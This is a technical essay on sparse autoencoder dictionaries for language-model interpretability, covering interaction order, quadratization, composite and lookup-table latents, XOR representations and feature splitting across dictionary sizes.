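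Even order two is achievable for a billion states, but the resulting latents are useless for interpretation. Suppose the states are arranged in a square grid with 31,623 rows and 31,623 columns, and each row and each column has its own latent. Every state is then the product of one row latent and one column latent, so 63,246 latents give every function order two. But each latent stands for an arbitrary collection of inputs, so reading it would teach us nothing. The counting argument gives a minimum dictionary size, but a dictionary that meets it can still have meaningless latents.

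### One function or many

A single known function needs only one latent, equal to the function itself, and $T$ known functions need at most $T$ latents at order one. The counting argument therefore applies to a dictionary that must represent a large family of functions. The right-hand side is the dimension of that family, which is the number of independent functions whose weighted sums produce all the others.

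The latent for a single function must be graded unless the function takes only two values. *Quadratic reformulations of nonlinear binary optimization problems* (Anthony, Boros and colleagues, 2017) shows that allowing only on/off functions is a severe restriction. For almost every real-valued function of $n$ on/off variables, the number of on/off functions needed to write it as a weighted sum of their pairwise products grows at least in proportion to $2^{n/2}$, even when they are chosen for that function. This is because only finitely many sets of on/off functions exist, and each small set can produce only a lower-dimensional slice of the space of real-valued functions, so together they can't fill it. The result doesn't apply to the latents of a real sparse autoencoder, which have graded activations.

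Families with a simple structure are much cheaper than the general case. The symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many features are on, include majority and parity. For 20 features this family has dimension 21, because the count can be anything from 0 to 20, so order one takes at least 20 latents. A formula in *Quadratization of Symmetric Pseudo-Boolean Functions* shows that 20 are enough. If $l$ is the number of features that are on, the latents are $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(l-1)$ and so on up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(l-19)$, and parity is

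$$l - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(l-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(l-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(l-3) + \dots$$

An encoder can compute each of these latents. It can't produce parity as a single latent, but it can produce 20 latents whose weighted sum is parity. The order falls from 20 to one, and the breadth is 20.

Functions of limited order are another family that needs few added variables. The functions of 20 features with order at most four have dimension 6,196, the same as in the sparse case, and the same 184 conjunctions reduce them all to order two. Anthony and colleagues prove that the number of added variables needed to reduce functions of order $d$ to order two grows like $n^{d/2}$. A typical function of order eight has roughly $n^8$ terms, but about $n^4$ added variables are enough to reduce it to order two.

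### Quadratization

Anthony and colleagues were working on quadratization, the optimisation technique of adding variables until a function is quadratic and so easier to minimise.

Rosenberg's procedure repeats the substitution of a new variable $z$ for a product $xy$, each time adding the penalty for $z \ne xy$ with a large multiplier $M$, until no term has degree above two. For the function $xyw$, with $M = 2$, the result is

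$$zw + 2\,(xy - 2xz - 2yz + 3z)$$

If $x$, $y$ and $w$ are all 1, the right answer is 1, but without the penalty the solver would set $z = 0$ and get 0. With the penalty, $z = 0$ gives 2 and $z = 1$ gives 1, so the minimum is correct. Boros and Gruber note that $M$ must exceed the largest absolute value of whatever multiplies $xy$, and that repeating the step produces very large coefficients, which make the final problem hard to solve.

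*Strongly Regular Graph Construction via Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026) uses the procedure to search for graphs in which the number of neighbours that two points share follows a fixed rule. A product of two variables represents whether two points share a given neighbour. The penalty squares the sum of these products, so the function has degree four. Giving each product its own variable makes the sum linear and its square quadratic. A graph with ten points has 45 original variables, one for each possible link, and needs 360 more.

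The general definition allows any quadratic function $g(x,z)$ whose smallest value over the added variables $z$ equals $f(x)$ for every $x$. Anthony and colleagues prove that some functions need at least $2^{n/2} - n - 1$ added variables, or 1,003 for 20 features. This lower bound is $\Omega(2^{n/2})$, meaning that it grows at least in proportion to $2^{n/2}$. They also prove that 2,046 added variables are always enough for 20 features, using the two-block dictionary of all conjunctions of the odd-numbered variables and all conjunctions of the even-numbered ones. Their lower bound comes from the same kind of count, because at the minimum each added variable can be written as an on/off function of $x$, and $f$ is then a weighted sum of products of at most two variables.

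The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes each latent once from the activation vector, and no later part of the network minimises over the latent's values. It needs no penalty to keep $z$ equal to $xy$, but it also can't adapt a latent to the function being evaluated. Dattani and Chau (2019), in *All 4-variable functions can be perfectly quadratized with only 1 auxiliary variable*, illustrate how much a solver gains from being able to adapt the added variable. Their formula for $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ turns it on when at least two of the four variables are on, while their formula for $-x_1x_2x_3x_4$ needs it on only when all four are. A dictionary that serves both functions has to fix its latents beforehand. The lower bounds therefore carry over to dictionaries, but a quadratization carries over only if an encoder could compute the added variables by a fixed rule.

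### Pairs of digits in addition

A language model appears to make this trade when it adds numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out sums such as 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, another finds its last digit, and later layers combine the two.

Their latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder reads the activations entering a network's MLP layers, which process each token separately, and predicts those layers' outputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads. Both produce their output as a sum of a few dictionary entries. A companion paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the largest cross-layer transcoder for this model had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token.

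Some latents respond to the last digit of one of the numbers. Others respond to a pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9, and directly raise the probability of answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call these lookup table features and conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers.

Suppose a dictionary had only single-digit latents, ten for each number. "The sum ends in 5" would be a sum of ten products, such as (first number ends in 6) × (second number ends in 9), so it would have order two and use 20 latents. With a latent for each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, the same function would be a sum of ten latents and have order one. The latent for 6 and 9 responds to the digits in either order. If the other pair latents do too, 55 of them cover every pair, and five are enough to determine whether the sum ends in 5: those for 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and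 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8.

Experiments support the claim that the model uses these latents. The latent for 6 and 9 also fires in some academic citations, where the model predicts a journal's year of publication from its volume number. In one case the volume number ended in 6, the year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Results in the companion paper fit the arithmetic less consistently. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59 changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to 9, but suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

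The counting argument alone doesn't account for the number of pair latents. Ten latents at order one, one for each possible answer, are enough to represent the last digit of the sum. The model has latents of this kind too, but it can't compute them from the separate digits in a single step. A latent computed that way that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, by the same identity that rules out a parity latent. The companion paper calls this the parallelogram constraint and explains the pair latents as the intermediate step that lets the model avoid it. The size of this part of the dictionary therefore depends on what one layer can compute as well as on how many functions the latents have to serve.

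The companion paper also cautions that its latents may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition in terms of positions on circles. If a last digit $a$ corresponds to the angle $\alpha = 36a$ degrees, and $b$ to $\beta = 36b$ degrees, the position of the sum follows from

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

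and a similar formula for the sine. Both have order two, like the formula in single-digit latents, but they need only four graded variables instead of 20 on/off ones.

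## Why training for sparsity produces composite latents

Training a sparse autoencoder lowers its reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for interaction order, and no setting lets a researcher specify fewer interactions. Composite latents appear because a latent for a common combination of features can lower the penalty without raising the error. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that an L1 penalty would lead autoencoders to learn such combinations instead of their component features.

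### One latent instead of two

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1, and both are on with strength 1. The activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$, which has length $\sqrt2$. With one latent for each feature, each latent has activation 1, so L1 and L0 are both 2. A composite latent with decoder direction $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$, also of length 1, reconstructs the same vector with a single activation of $\sqrt2$. This lowers L1 to about 1.41 and L0 to 1. For $k$ perpendicular features that are on together with strength 1, a composite latent lowers L1 from $k$ to $\sqrt k$.

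There is no saving if the latents for the two parts fire as well. Till notes that the encoder therefore needs negative weights, so that one feature can switch off the other's latent. A reader of the essay worked out an example. If $a$ and $b$ are the two features, each 0 or 1, then three latents are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,(a + b - 1)\big)$$

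The three latents stand for "A but not B", "B but not A" and "A and B", and exactly one of them is on whenever A or B is on. This is a one-hot code for the states of the two features, so every function of $a$ and $b$ has order one in this code. The sparsity penalty removes the interactions, although it only measures activations. Breadth increases, because checking whether A is on now takes two latents instead of one.

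Till's second worry is that common combinations will crowd out rare features. Take a dictionary with room for three latents, and add a rare third feature C, perpendicular to the others. The dictionary can hold A, B and C, or it can hold the three latents above and ignore C. If the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times L1, the second choice saves about $0.59\lambda$ each time A and B are on together. Each time C is on, it costs an error of 1 but avoids a penalty of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ignoring C gives the lower loss if A and B occur together more than about 15 times as often as C does. (This leaves out the slight shrinkage of activations that the penalty also causes.)

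A fourth latent could represent C, but Till doubts that training would always use it for that. A composite latent has a fixed direction, so it fits only one ratio of A's strength to B's. If A has strength $a$ and B has strength $b$, the composite for equal strengths leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2/2$. When the ratio varies, adding a second composite for another common ratio may lower the loss more than adding a latent for C.

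Weakening the sparsity penalty would reduce the incentive to learn combinations, but it would also weaken the incentive to give each feature its own latent. Till sees no reason to expect a penalty strength that avoids both problems, and proposes a further penalty on similarity between decoder directions. One reader tried this with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 and L0 rose from about 17 to 18, so the extra penalty had little effect on reconstruction or sparsity, at least in a model this small. The test didn't establish whether each latent now represented a single feature.

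### Autoencoders trained on known features

Nobody knows the right list of features in a language model, so Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on synthetic data in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. The data has four features in two sets, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Each input contains one feature from each set, as a coloured shape has one colour and one shape, and all four pairs are equally common. A small network first learned to store the features in two dimensions. It put $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of another. The researchers then trained autoencoders on these activations, varying the learning rate and the penalty each by a factor of a hundred and running each setting five times.

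When the two strengths in an input were always equal, the latents tended to point between the axes, along the directions of pairs. Only one setting produced a run that mostly found single features. When the strengths varied independently, almost all the autoencoders learned the four pairs cleanly. A few runs found single features, but other runs with the same setting found pairs and had a lower loss.

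Anders and colleagues were surprised that independent strengths made the effect stronger, since no single direction can then represent a pair exactly. The L1 penalty still favours the pair directions, though by less. To rebuild an input with strengths $a$ and $b$, latents along the axes need a total activation of $a + b$. Latents along the pair directions need

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$$

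If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these average 1 and 0.94. Here L1 favours composites even though two latents are active in both cases (L0 = 2).

One reader objected that the autoencoders had not failed, because their only inputs are points in a plane, and someone could have generated the same points using the pair directions as the features. Anders and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that pairs are probably the more natural description of data that always comes in pairs, so they ran a version in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. More autoencoders found the features, but no setting made them do so reliably.

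This last result is weaker evidence for Till's argument than it looks. A lone feature of strength $a$ adds $a$ to the L1 penalty if it has its own latent, and $\sqrt2\,a$ if the latents are pair directions. With 75% lone features, the average penalty is 0.63 for single-feature latents and 0.77 for pair latents, so a well-trained autoencoder should find the single features. The two averages are equal at about 22% lone features. The runs that ended with pairs probably got stuck. In the equal-strength experiment, many runs missed even the exact pair directions, and Till similarly suggested that such small autoencoders fall easily into local minima.

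In this design, a dictionary of pairs also needs no more latents than a dictionary of features, because two sets of two features give four features and four pairs. Two sets of $n$ give $2n$ features and $n^2$ pairs, and Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the features once each pair is rare enough. A reader pointed to an earlier experiment with far more features and dimensions, in which autoencoders did recover the features under some settings. Anders replied that the problem might return even with many features if some of them nearly always occur together.

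Till's proposed penalty did not help in this test. The four pair directions are the four feature directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the spacing within each set is the same, and so is a penalty on similarity. When the experimenters penalised the absolute value of the similarity, some latents collapsed onto one another.

### When L0 is too low or too high

Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents directly instead of using an L1 penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that this limit can also corrupt latents. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the average number of active latents per input doesn't have to be a whole number.

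Their smallest test has five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so an average of two are active at once. One of them, $f_0$, tends to occur with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started another autoencoder at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of $f_0$. When they made the correlations negative, the component became negative too. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

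A small calculation shows why mixing features lowers the error. Suppose $f_1$ is on, only one latent may fire, and $f_0$ is also on 70% of the time with strength 1. If the latent adds only $f_1$, the average squared error is 0.7. If it also adds $0.7 f_0$ every time, the error is 0.21. The mixed latent fires for $f_1$ and adds $0.7 f_0$ whether or not $f_0$ is present, so it is not a conjunction and does not capture the interaction between the two features.

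In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at once, and an L0 of 11 again produced the correct latents. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures, because the extra activations allow several decompositions that fit equally well.

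Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 in language models by measuring how strongly ordinary inputs project onto the decoder directions. If each latent stands for one rare feature, most of these projections should be close to zero, whereas mixed latents overlap with many inputs. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and in both models the projections rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small sets of latents also predicted the labels in more than 100 classification tasks best at an L0 of about 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 under 100. There may be no single correct value, because at an L0 of 750 in one layer of Gemma, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed.

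The dictionaries in these toy experiments had exactly as many latents as there were features, which left no spare latents for combinations. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict Till's doubt that any level of sparsity works, although they seem to. A correct L0 prevents one kind of mixing, but it doesn't determine what an autoencoder does with a dictionary that is larger than it needs.

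### One latent for each ray of data

For very large dictionaries the objective has a known best solution. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies an idealised problem with no encoder. Training chooses the decoder directions $w_d$, each of length 1, a shift $b$, and a separate non-negative activation $z_{id}$ for every latent on every data point, so as to minimise the average over data points of

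$$\Big\lVert x_i - b - \sum_d z_{id}\,w_d \Big\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_d z_{id}$$

Suppose a solution has two latents active on one data point, with different directions, that together contribute the vector $v = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2$. A new latent that points along $v$, with activation $\lVert v \rVert$, can replace them on that data point without changing the reconstruction. By the triangle inequality, $\lVert v \rVert$ is less than $z_1 + z_2$, so the loss is lower. The saving from 2 to $\sqrt2$ is the case where the directions are perpendicular and the activations are equal. With enough latents, the same replacement works for every data point that activates more than one. There is therefore a best solution with one latent per data point, a result that Dorrell takes from earlier work by Bach and colleagues.

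Fewer latents are often enough, because data points in the same direction from $b$ can share one. The number needed is the number of rays from $b$ that together pass through the data. The penalty reduces this number further, because a point at distance $r$ from $b$ gets an activation of $r - \lambda$, or zero if $r$ is smaller than $\lambda$, so points within $\lambda$ of $b$ need no latent. Dorrell also derives a test for when to stop adding latents. If small changes can't improve a solution and no data point has an error larger than $\lambda$, adding more latents can't lower the loss.

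The shift $b$ matters because every distance is measured from it. When $\lambda$ is very small, the loss is proportional to the sum of the distances from $b$ to the data points, which is smallest when $b$ is the geometric median. For data in the shape of a cross, the geometric median is at the centre, and four rays from it cover all the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on such data, and only four were ever active.

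In the example of coloured shapes, the geometric median of the nine points is their average if colours and shapes have perpendicular directions of length 1. The nine points lie on nine different rays, so with a small penalty the best dictionary has nine composite latents. The L1 norm of the latent activations is then about 1.15 for each coloured shape, compared with 1.63 for separate colour and shape latents measured from the same $b$. If the strengths of colour and shape also varied independently, there would be many more rays and even nine latents would be too few. In the limit, adding latents for more rays produces the dictionary that Smith described, which has an interaction order of one and no explanatory value.

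A real autoencoder may not be able to reach this solution, because its encoder must compute each activation with one weighted sum and a ReLU. Dorrell presents the result as being about the objective, not any particular encoder. The two problems coincide in some cases, such as when the decoder directions are perpendicular. When a reader of Till's essay raised the same limit, Till replied that one encoder layer probably couldn't stop a latent from firing on nearby inputs unless all inputs had the same length.

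A latent cannot fire for a point halfway between two others without also firing for at least one of them. Its value before the ReLU at the middle point is the average of its values at the other two, so if that average is positive, at least one of those values is positive too.

### Which combinations one encoder unit can detect

On/off features avoid this difficulty, because none of their states lies between other states. Suppose the encoder can compute each feature as a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. To detect one state, a unit can add up the features that should be on, subtract those that should be off, and fire only if the result reaches its maximum. The latents for "A and B" and "A but not B" work this way. Functions that compare a weighted sum with a threshold are called threshold functions.

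The identity that ruled out a parity latent also shows that XOR, the parity of two features, is not a threshold function. A unit that fires for each feature alone must also fire when both are present or when neither is. Of the 16 on/off functions of two features, XOR and its opposite are the only ones that a single unit can't compute. *The XOR Problem*, a university course chapter, connects this result with the decline in neural network research between about 1969 and 1986, and notes that a network with one hidden layer can compute XOR.

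An encoder is such a layer, so it can supply units from which a weighted sum gives XOR, such as OR minus AND. The ReLU units whose weighted sum is the parity of 20 features are a larger example, and their on/off counterparts give a simpler formula. If $T_j$ is 1 when at least $j$ of $k$ features are on, then

$$\mathrm{parity} = T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4 + \dots \pm T_k$$

However, training for sparsity doesn't encourage the dictionary to learn counting units. They don't show which features are on, so the activation vector can't be reconstructed from them, and the dictionary would still need latents for the features. If the dictionary instead has one latent for every non-empty state, parity is also a plain sum, taken over the latents for all states with an odd number of features on. The two dictionaries compare as follows for ten features.

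| Dictionary | Size | Latents on when four features are on | Latents to read for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features and ten counting units | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| One latent for each non-empty state | 1,023 | 1 | 512 |

Parity has order one in both dictionaries. The sparser dictionary is about fifty times as large, and a reader has to look at about fifty times as many of its latents. A dictionary with a lower L0 can therefore have a much greater breadth.

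### XOR directions in language models

An encoder can still read an XOR if the network already stores it along a separate direction. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in an online discussion that language models often store XORs this way, even when the features have no obvious connection. Marks thought the claim absurd and ran experiments to refute it (*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, 2024).

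Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, some of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. The XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" has no evident use, but linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B detected it almost perfectly. The same happened with every other pair of features that Marks tried. A probe that computes only OR would score 75%, because OR and XOR agree in three of the four states. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes did no better than that, so the XOR directions came from something the model had learned.

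Later evidence was more mixed. One reader tried to repeat the experiment on another model, using the sentiment of product reviews as the second feature. Probes detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, other readers got above 75% on the XOR only in the last layer at one point in training. XORs of two features are probably common in large models, but not universal.

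A model also cannot have a direction for every parity of many features. A proof in the replies to Marks shows that a model needs roughly $2^{n/2}$ dimensions for linear probes to read all parities of $n$ independent features. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features. With more features, there are some parities that no linear probe can read, so no single latent could detect them.

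A model may also have an XOR direction that it does not use. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network with 1,000 ReLU units to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs among 100 on/off inputs, three of which were on at a time. Each unit learned to weight every input by one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes according to the weight they give each input. If we leave out the other inputs and add a constant of 0.05, the classes respond as follows.

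| Inputs on | Both weights positive (P) | Only first positive (Q) | Only second positive (R) | Both negative (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination $4(P + N - Q - R)$ is AND. The four columns are linearly independent, so other weights give any other function of the two inputs, including XOR, which is about $6.7\,(Q + R) - 13.3\,N$. The network learned units for AND, and XOR became readable as a by-product. Even with one unit available for each pair, the network shared units among the ANDs instead of giving each its own. A sparse autoencoder that lists combinations one by one may therefore describe the computation in a quite different form from the one the network uses.

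In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, Newgas uses this to answer a puzzle that Marks raised. If a probe for A is trained only on examples in which B is off, A and "A XOR B" fit those examples equally well, but they give opposite answers once B is on. In practice, probes often still work after such a change. Newgas attributes this to XOR needing larger weights, which probe training usually penalises. In the simplified table, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 27 for XOR and about 13 for the first input alone.

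Shah offered a related explanation, that basic features vary more strongly in the activations than XORs do. Marks's data fit this explanation, since "contains not" and "starts with Alice" appeared in the first and third directions of greatest variation, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. Reconstructing a weak direction reduces an autoencoder's error only slightly, so a latent for an XOR helps less than one for a common conjunction. An XOR that the model relies on could be an exception, such as Shah's example of negation, where "not" reverses whether a statement is true.

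## Feature splitting: what a larger dictionary adds

Researchers noticed that larger dictionaries have narrower latents before Till explained why a sparsity penalty favours combinations. Bricken and colleagues named this narrowing "feature splitting" in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same one-layer model. Some of the narrower latents are combinations of broader ones. Others divide a category or represent something missing from the smaller dictionary.

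### The first reports

Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent fired on all base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers saw that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for.

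The digit latent also did much less than the others to promote a digit as the model's next token. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit.

Splitting was less tidy in technical writing. One latent in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical prose and promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary had separate latents for "the" in texts on machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitational physics, and the machine learning latent promoted "dataset" and "classifier". The links from broad to narrow latents did not form a tree, because latents merged as well as split. Small dictionaries often had latents for a particular token in any context, or for any token in a particular context, while larger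 ones had latents for a particular token in a particular context.

Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

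Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. In each dictionary, the chance that it did passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever fired. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion such latents. Templeton and colleagues add that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" identify New York City when both are active.

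### Refinement, composition and novelty

A dictionary can grow in three ways, which have different effects on the apparent interaction order.

Refinement divides a category into parts. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent $p$ for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas ($c$), periods ($s$) and question marks ($q$). If exactly one of these is on whenever the old latent was, then $p = c + s + q$. A function such as $p\,y$, where $y$ is another latent, becomes $cy + sy + qy$. The order is still two, but the breadth rises from two latents to four.

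In composition, a larger dictionary adds a single latent for a combination of existing latents. For example, a New York City latent would represent the combination of the two latents in Templeton and colleagues' example. As with "blue square", the interaction order falls from two to one, and L0 also falls if the two original latents stop firing.

A novel latent adds information that the smaller dictionary did not have. Suppose two inputs differ only in that one mentions an earthquake, and the smaller dictionary's latents have the same activations on both. Then no polynomial of any degree in those latents can distinguish the inputs, so "mentions an earthquake" has no interaction order in that dictionary. If the larger dictionary adds a latent that detects earthquake mentions, the feature has order one there.

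| Kind of growth | Order of functions of the old latents | Breadth | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
| Composition | Falls where the new product occurs | Falls for the combination, can rise for its parts | Falls |
| Novelty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |

Composition is the only kind of growth that directly trades dictionary size for interaction order. Identifying the kind of growth requires comparing whole dictionaries, not just looking at the new latent. For example, if the 512-latent dictionary already had a general latent for digits, "digit in base64" is a conjunction of two existing latents. If it did not, the new latent captures a distinction that the smaller dictionary lacked.

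### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method for this called stitching. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

An autoencoder's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a latent from one dictionary can be added to another without conversion. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the same content, which is now added twice, and they call the inserted latent a reconstruction latent.

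Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they used the cosine similarity between decoder directions as a shortcut. It is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compared each latent in the larger dictionary with its closest match in the smaller one, and classified it as novel if the similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They based these thresholds on the similarity at which inserting latents stopped helping.

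Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked each latent in the smaller dictionary to every latent in the larger one whose similarity to it was above the threshold. They then swapped each connected group as a unit, removing the smaller dictionary's latents and inserting the larger dictionary's. By adding the novel latents first and then making these swaps, they could move gradually from the smaller dictionary to the larger one.

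Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, and adding them to the smallest dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. One novel latent was for the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary. Two dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of their latents, so the increase in size accounts for most of the novel ones.

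Adding novel latents raises L0 because no latents are removed. Swapping reconstruction latents lowers L0 on average, as expected under composition, whereas refinement into mutually exclusive parts would leave it unchanged. But more precise latents may also lower L0 by firing less often on inputs where they don't belong, so the drop doesn't prove composition.

The effect of the swaps on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report in their main text that swaps lower it on average, but write in an appendix caption that they generally raise it. Both could be true if most swaps raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot. The error is about 2.45 after the novel latents are added and 2.22 for the larger dictionary at the end of the process, so the swaps together should lower it.

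The groups provide more direct evidence of composition. Some latents in the larger dictionary were very similar to several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to latents for "blue" and "square". This matches the merging Bricken and colleagues had seen.

The whole GPT-2 series shows how the benefits of size change:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
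| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first 768 extra latents lowered the error by 0.50, and the last 49,152 lowered it by 0.07. From 6,144 latents upwards, the error kept falling while L0 stayed about the same. Novelty alone would have raised L0 and composition alone would have lowered it, so the larger dictionaries probably contain both.

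### What cosine similarity can miss

A composite latent can fall below the similarity threshold and be wrongly classed as novel. Suppose its direction is the sum of $k$ perpendicular directions of equal length, each of which has a latent in the smaller dictionary. Its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. At a threshold of 0.7, a composite of two barely counts as a reconstruction latent, and a composite of three counts as novel even though it adds no information. At 0.4, composites of up to six parts count as reconstruction latents.

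Unequal parts cause a different error. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, the composite's similarities to them are 0.89 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.7, the composite matches only the larger part and looks like a refinement of it. Counting the latents with several matches therefore probably understates composition. Still, Leask and colleagues found that inserting latents below the threshold usually lowered reconstruction error, so composites mistaken for novel latents can't make up most of the novel group between the two smallest dictionaries.

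A latent's decoder direction also doesn't show when the latent fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even when both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly.

They also work out the similarities for an ideal split, in which a latent divides into parts that share its direction, fire on separate inputs and keep its activation on those inputs. Each part's direction has a cosine similarity of 1 to the original's. Its activation similarity is the square root of its share of the original latent's energy (average squared activation). If the "San Francisco" latent split into eleven equal parts in this way, each would have an activation similarity of only 0.30 to the original.

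Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing activations only on tokens where one of the two latents fires, then repeating the comparison for the other latent and keeping the higher result. On the tokens where a part fires, its activations match those of the original, so the similarity is 1 however small the part is. A conjunction would likewise match each of its components. In practice, the similarity of directions and the similarity of activations often agree. For their smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other where the cosine similarity of directions was above 0.5.

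### Two readings of the finest latents

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which cluster in similar directions because they have similar effects on the model. A small dictionary has room for only one latent per cluster, so it represents the same features less specifically. If this is right, the most specific latents are the real units, a small dictionary is a useful summary of them, and its exact size matters little.

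Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, similarly assume that each layer has an ideal number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents than that misses some concepts or merges them, while a larger one has spare latents that never fire or duplicate others.

Leask and colleagues interpret feature splitting in almost the opposite way, arguing that many latents in large dictionaries are composites of simpler units, some of which already have latents in smaller dictionaries. If so, spare latents can represent common combinations of these units instead of being inactive or redundant.

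The readings make different predictions:

| | The finest latents are true features | The finest latents are composites |
|---|---|---|
| As the dictionary grows | Splitting stops when every feature has a latent | Splitting continues while common combinations remain |
| Broader latents that a fine latent resembles | Usually one | Often several |
| Direction of a fine latent | Contains something its broader relatives lack | Is close to a sum of simpler directions |
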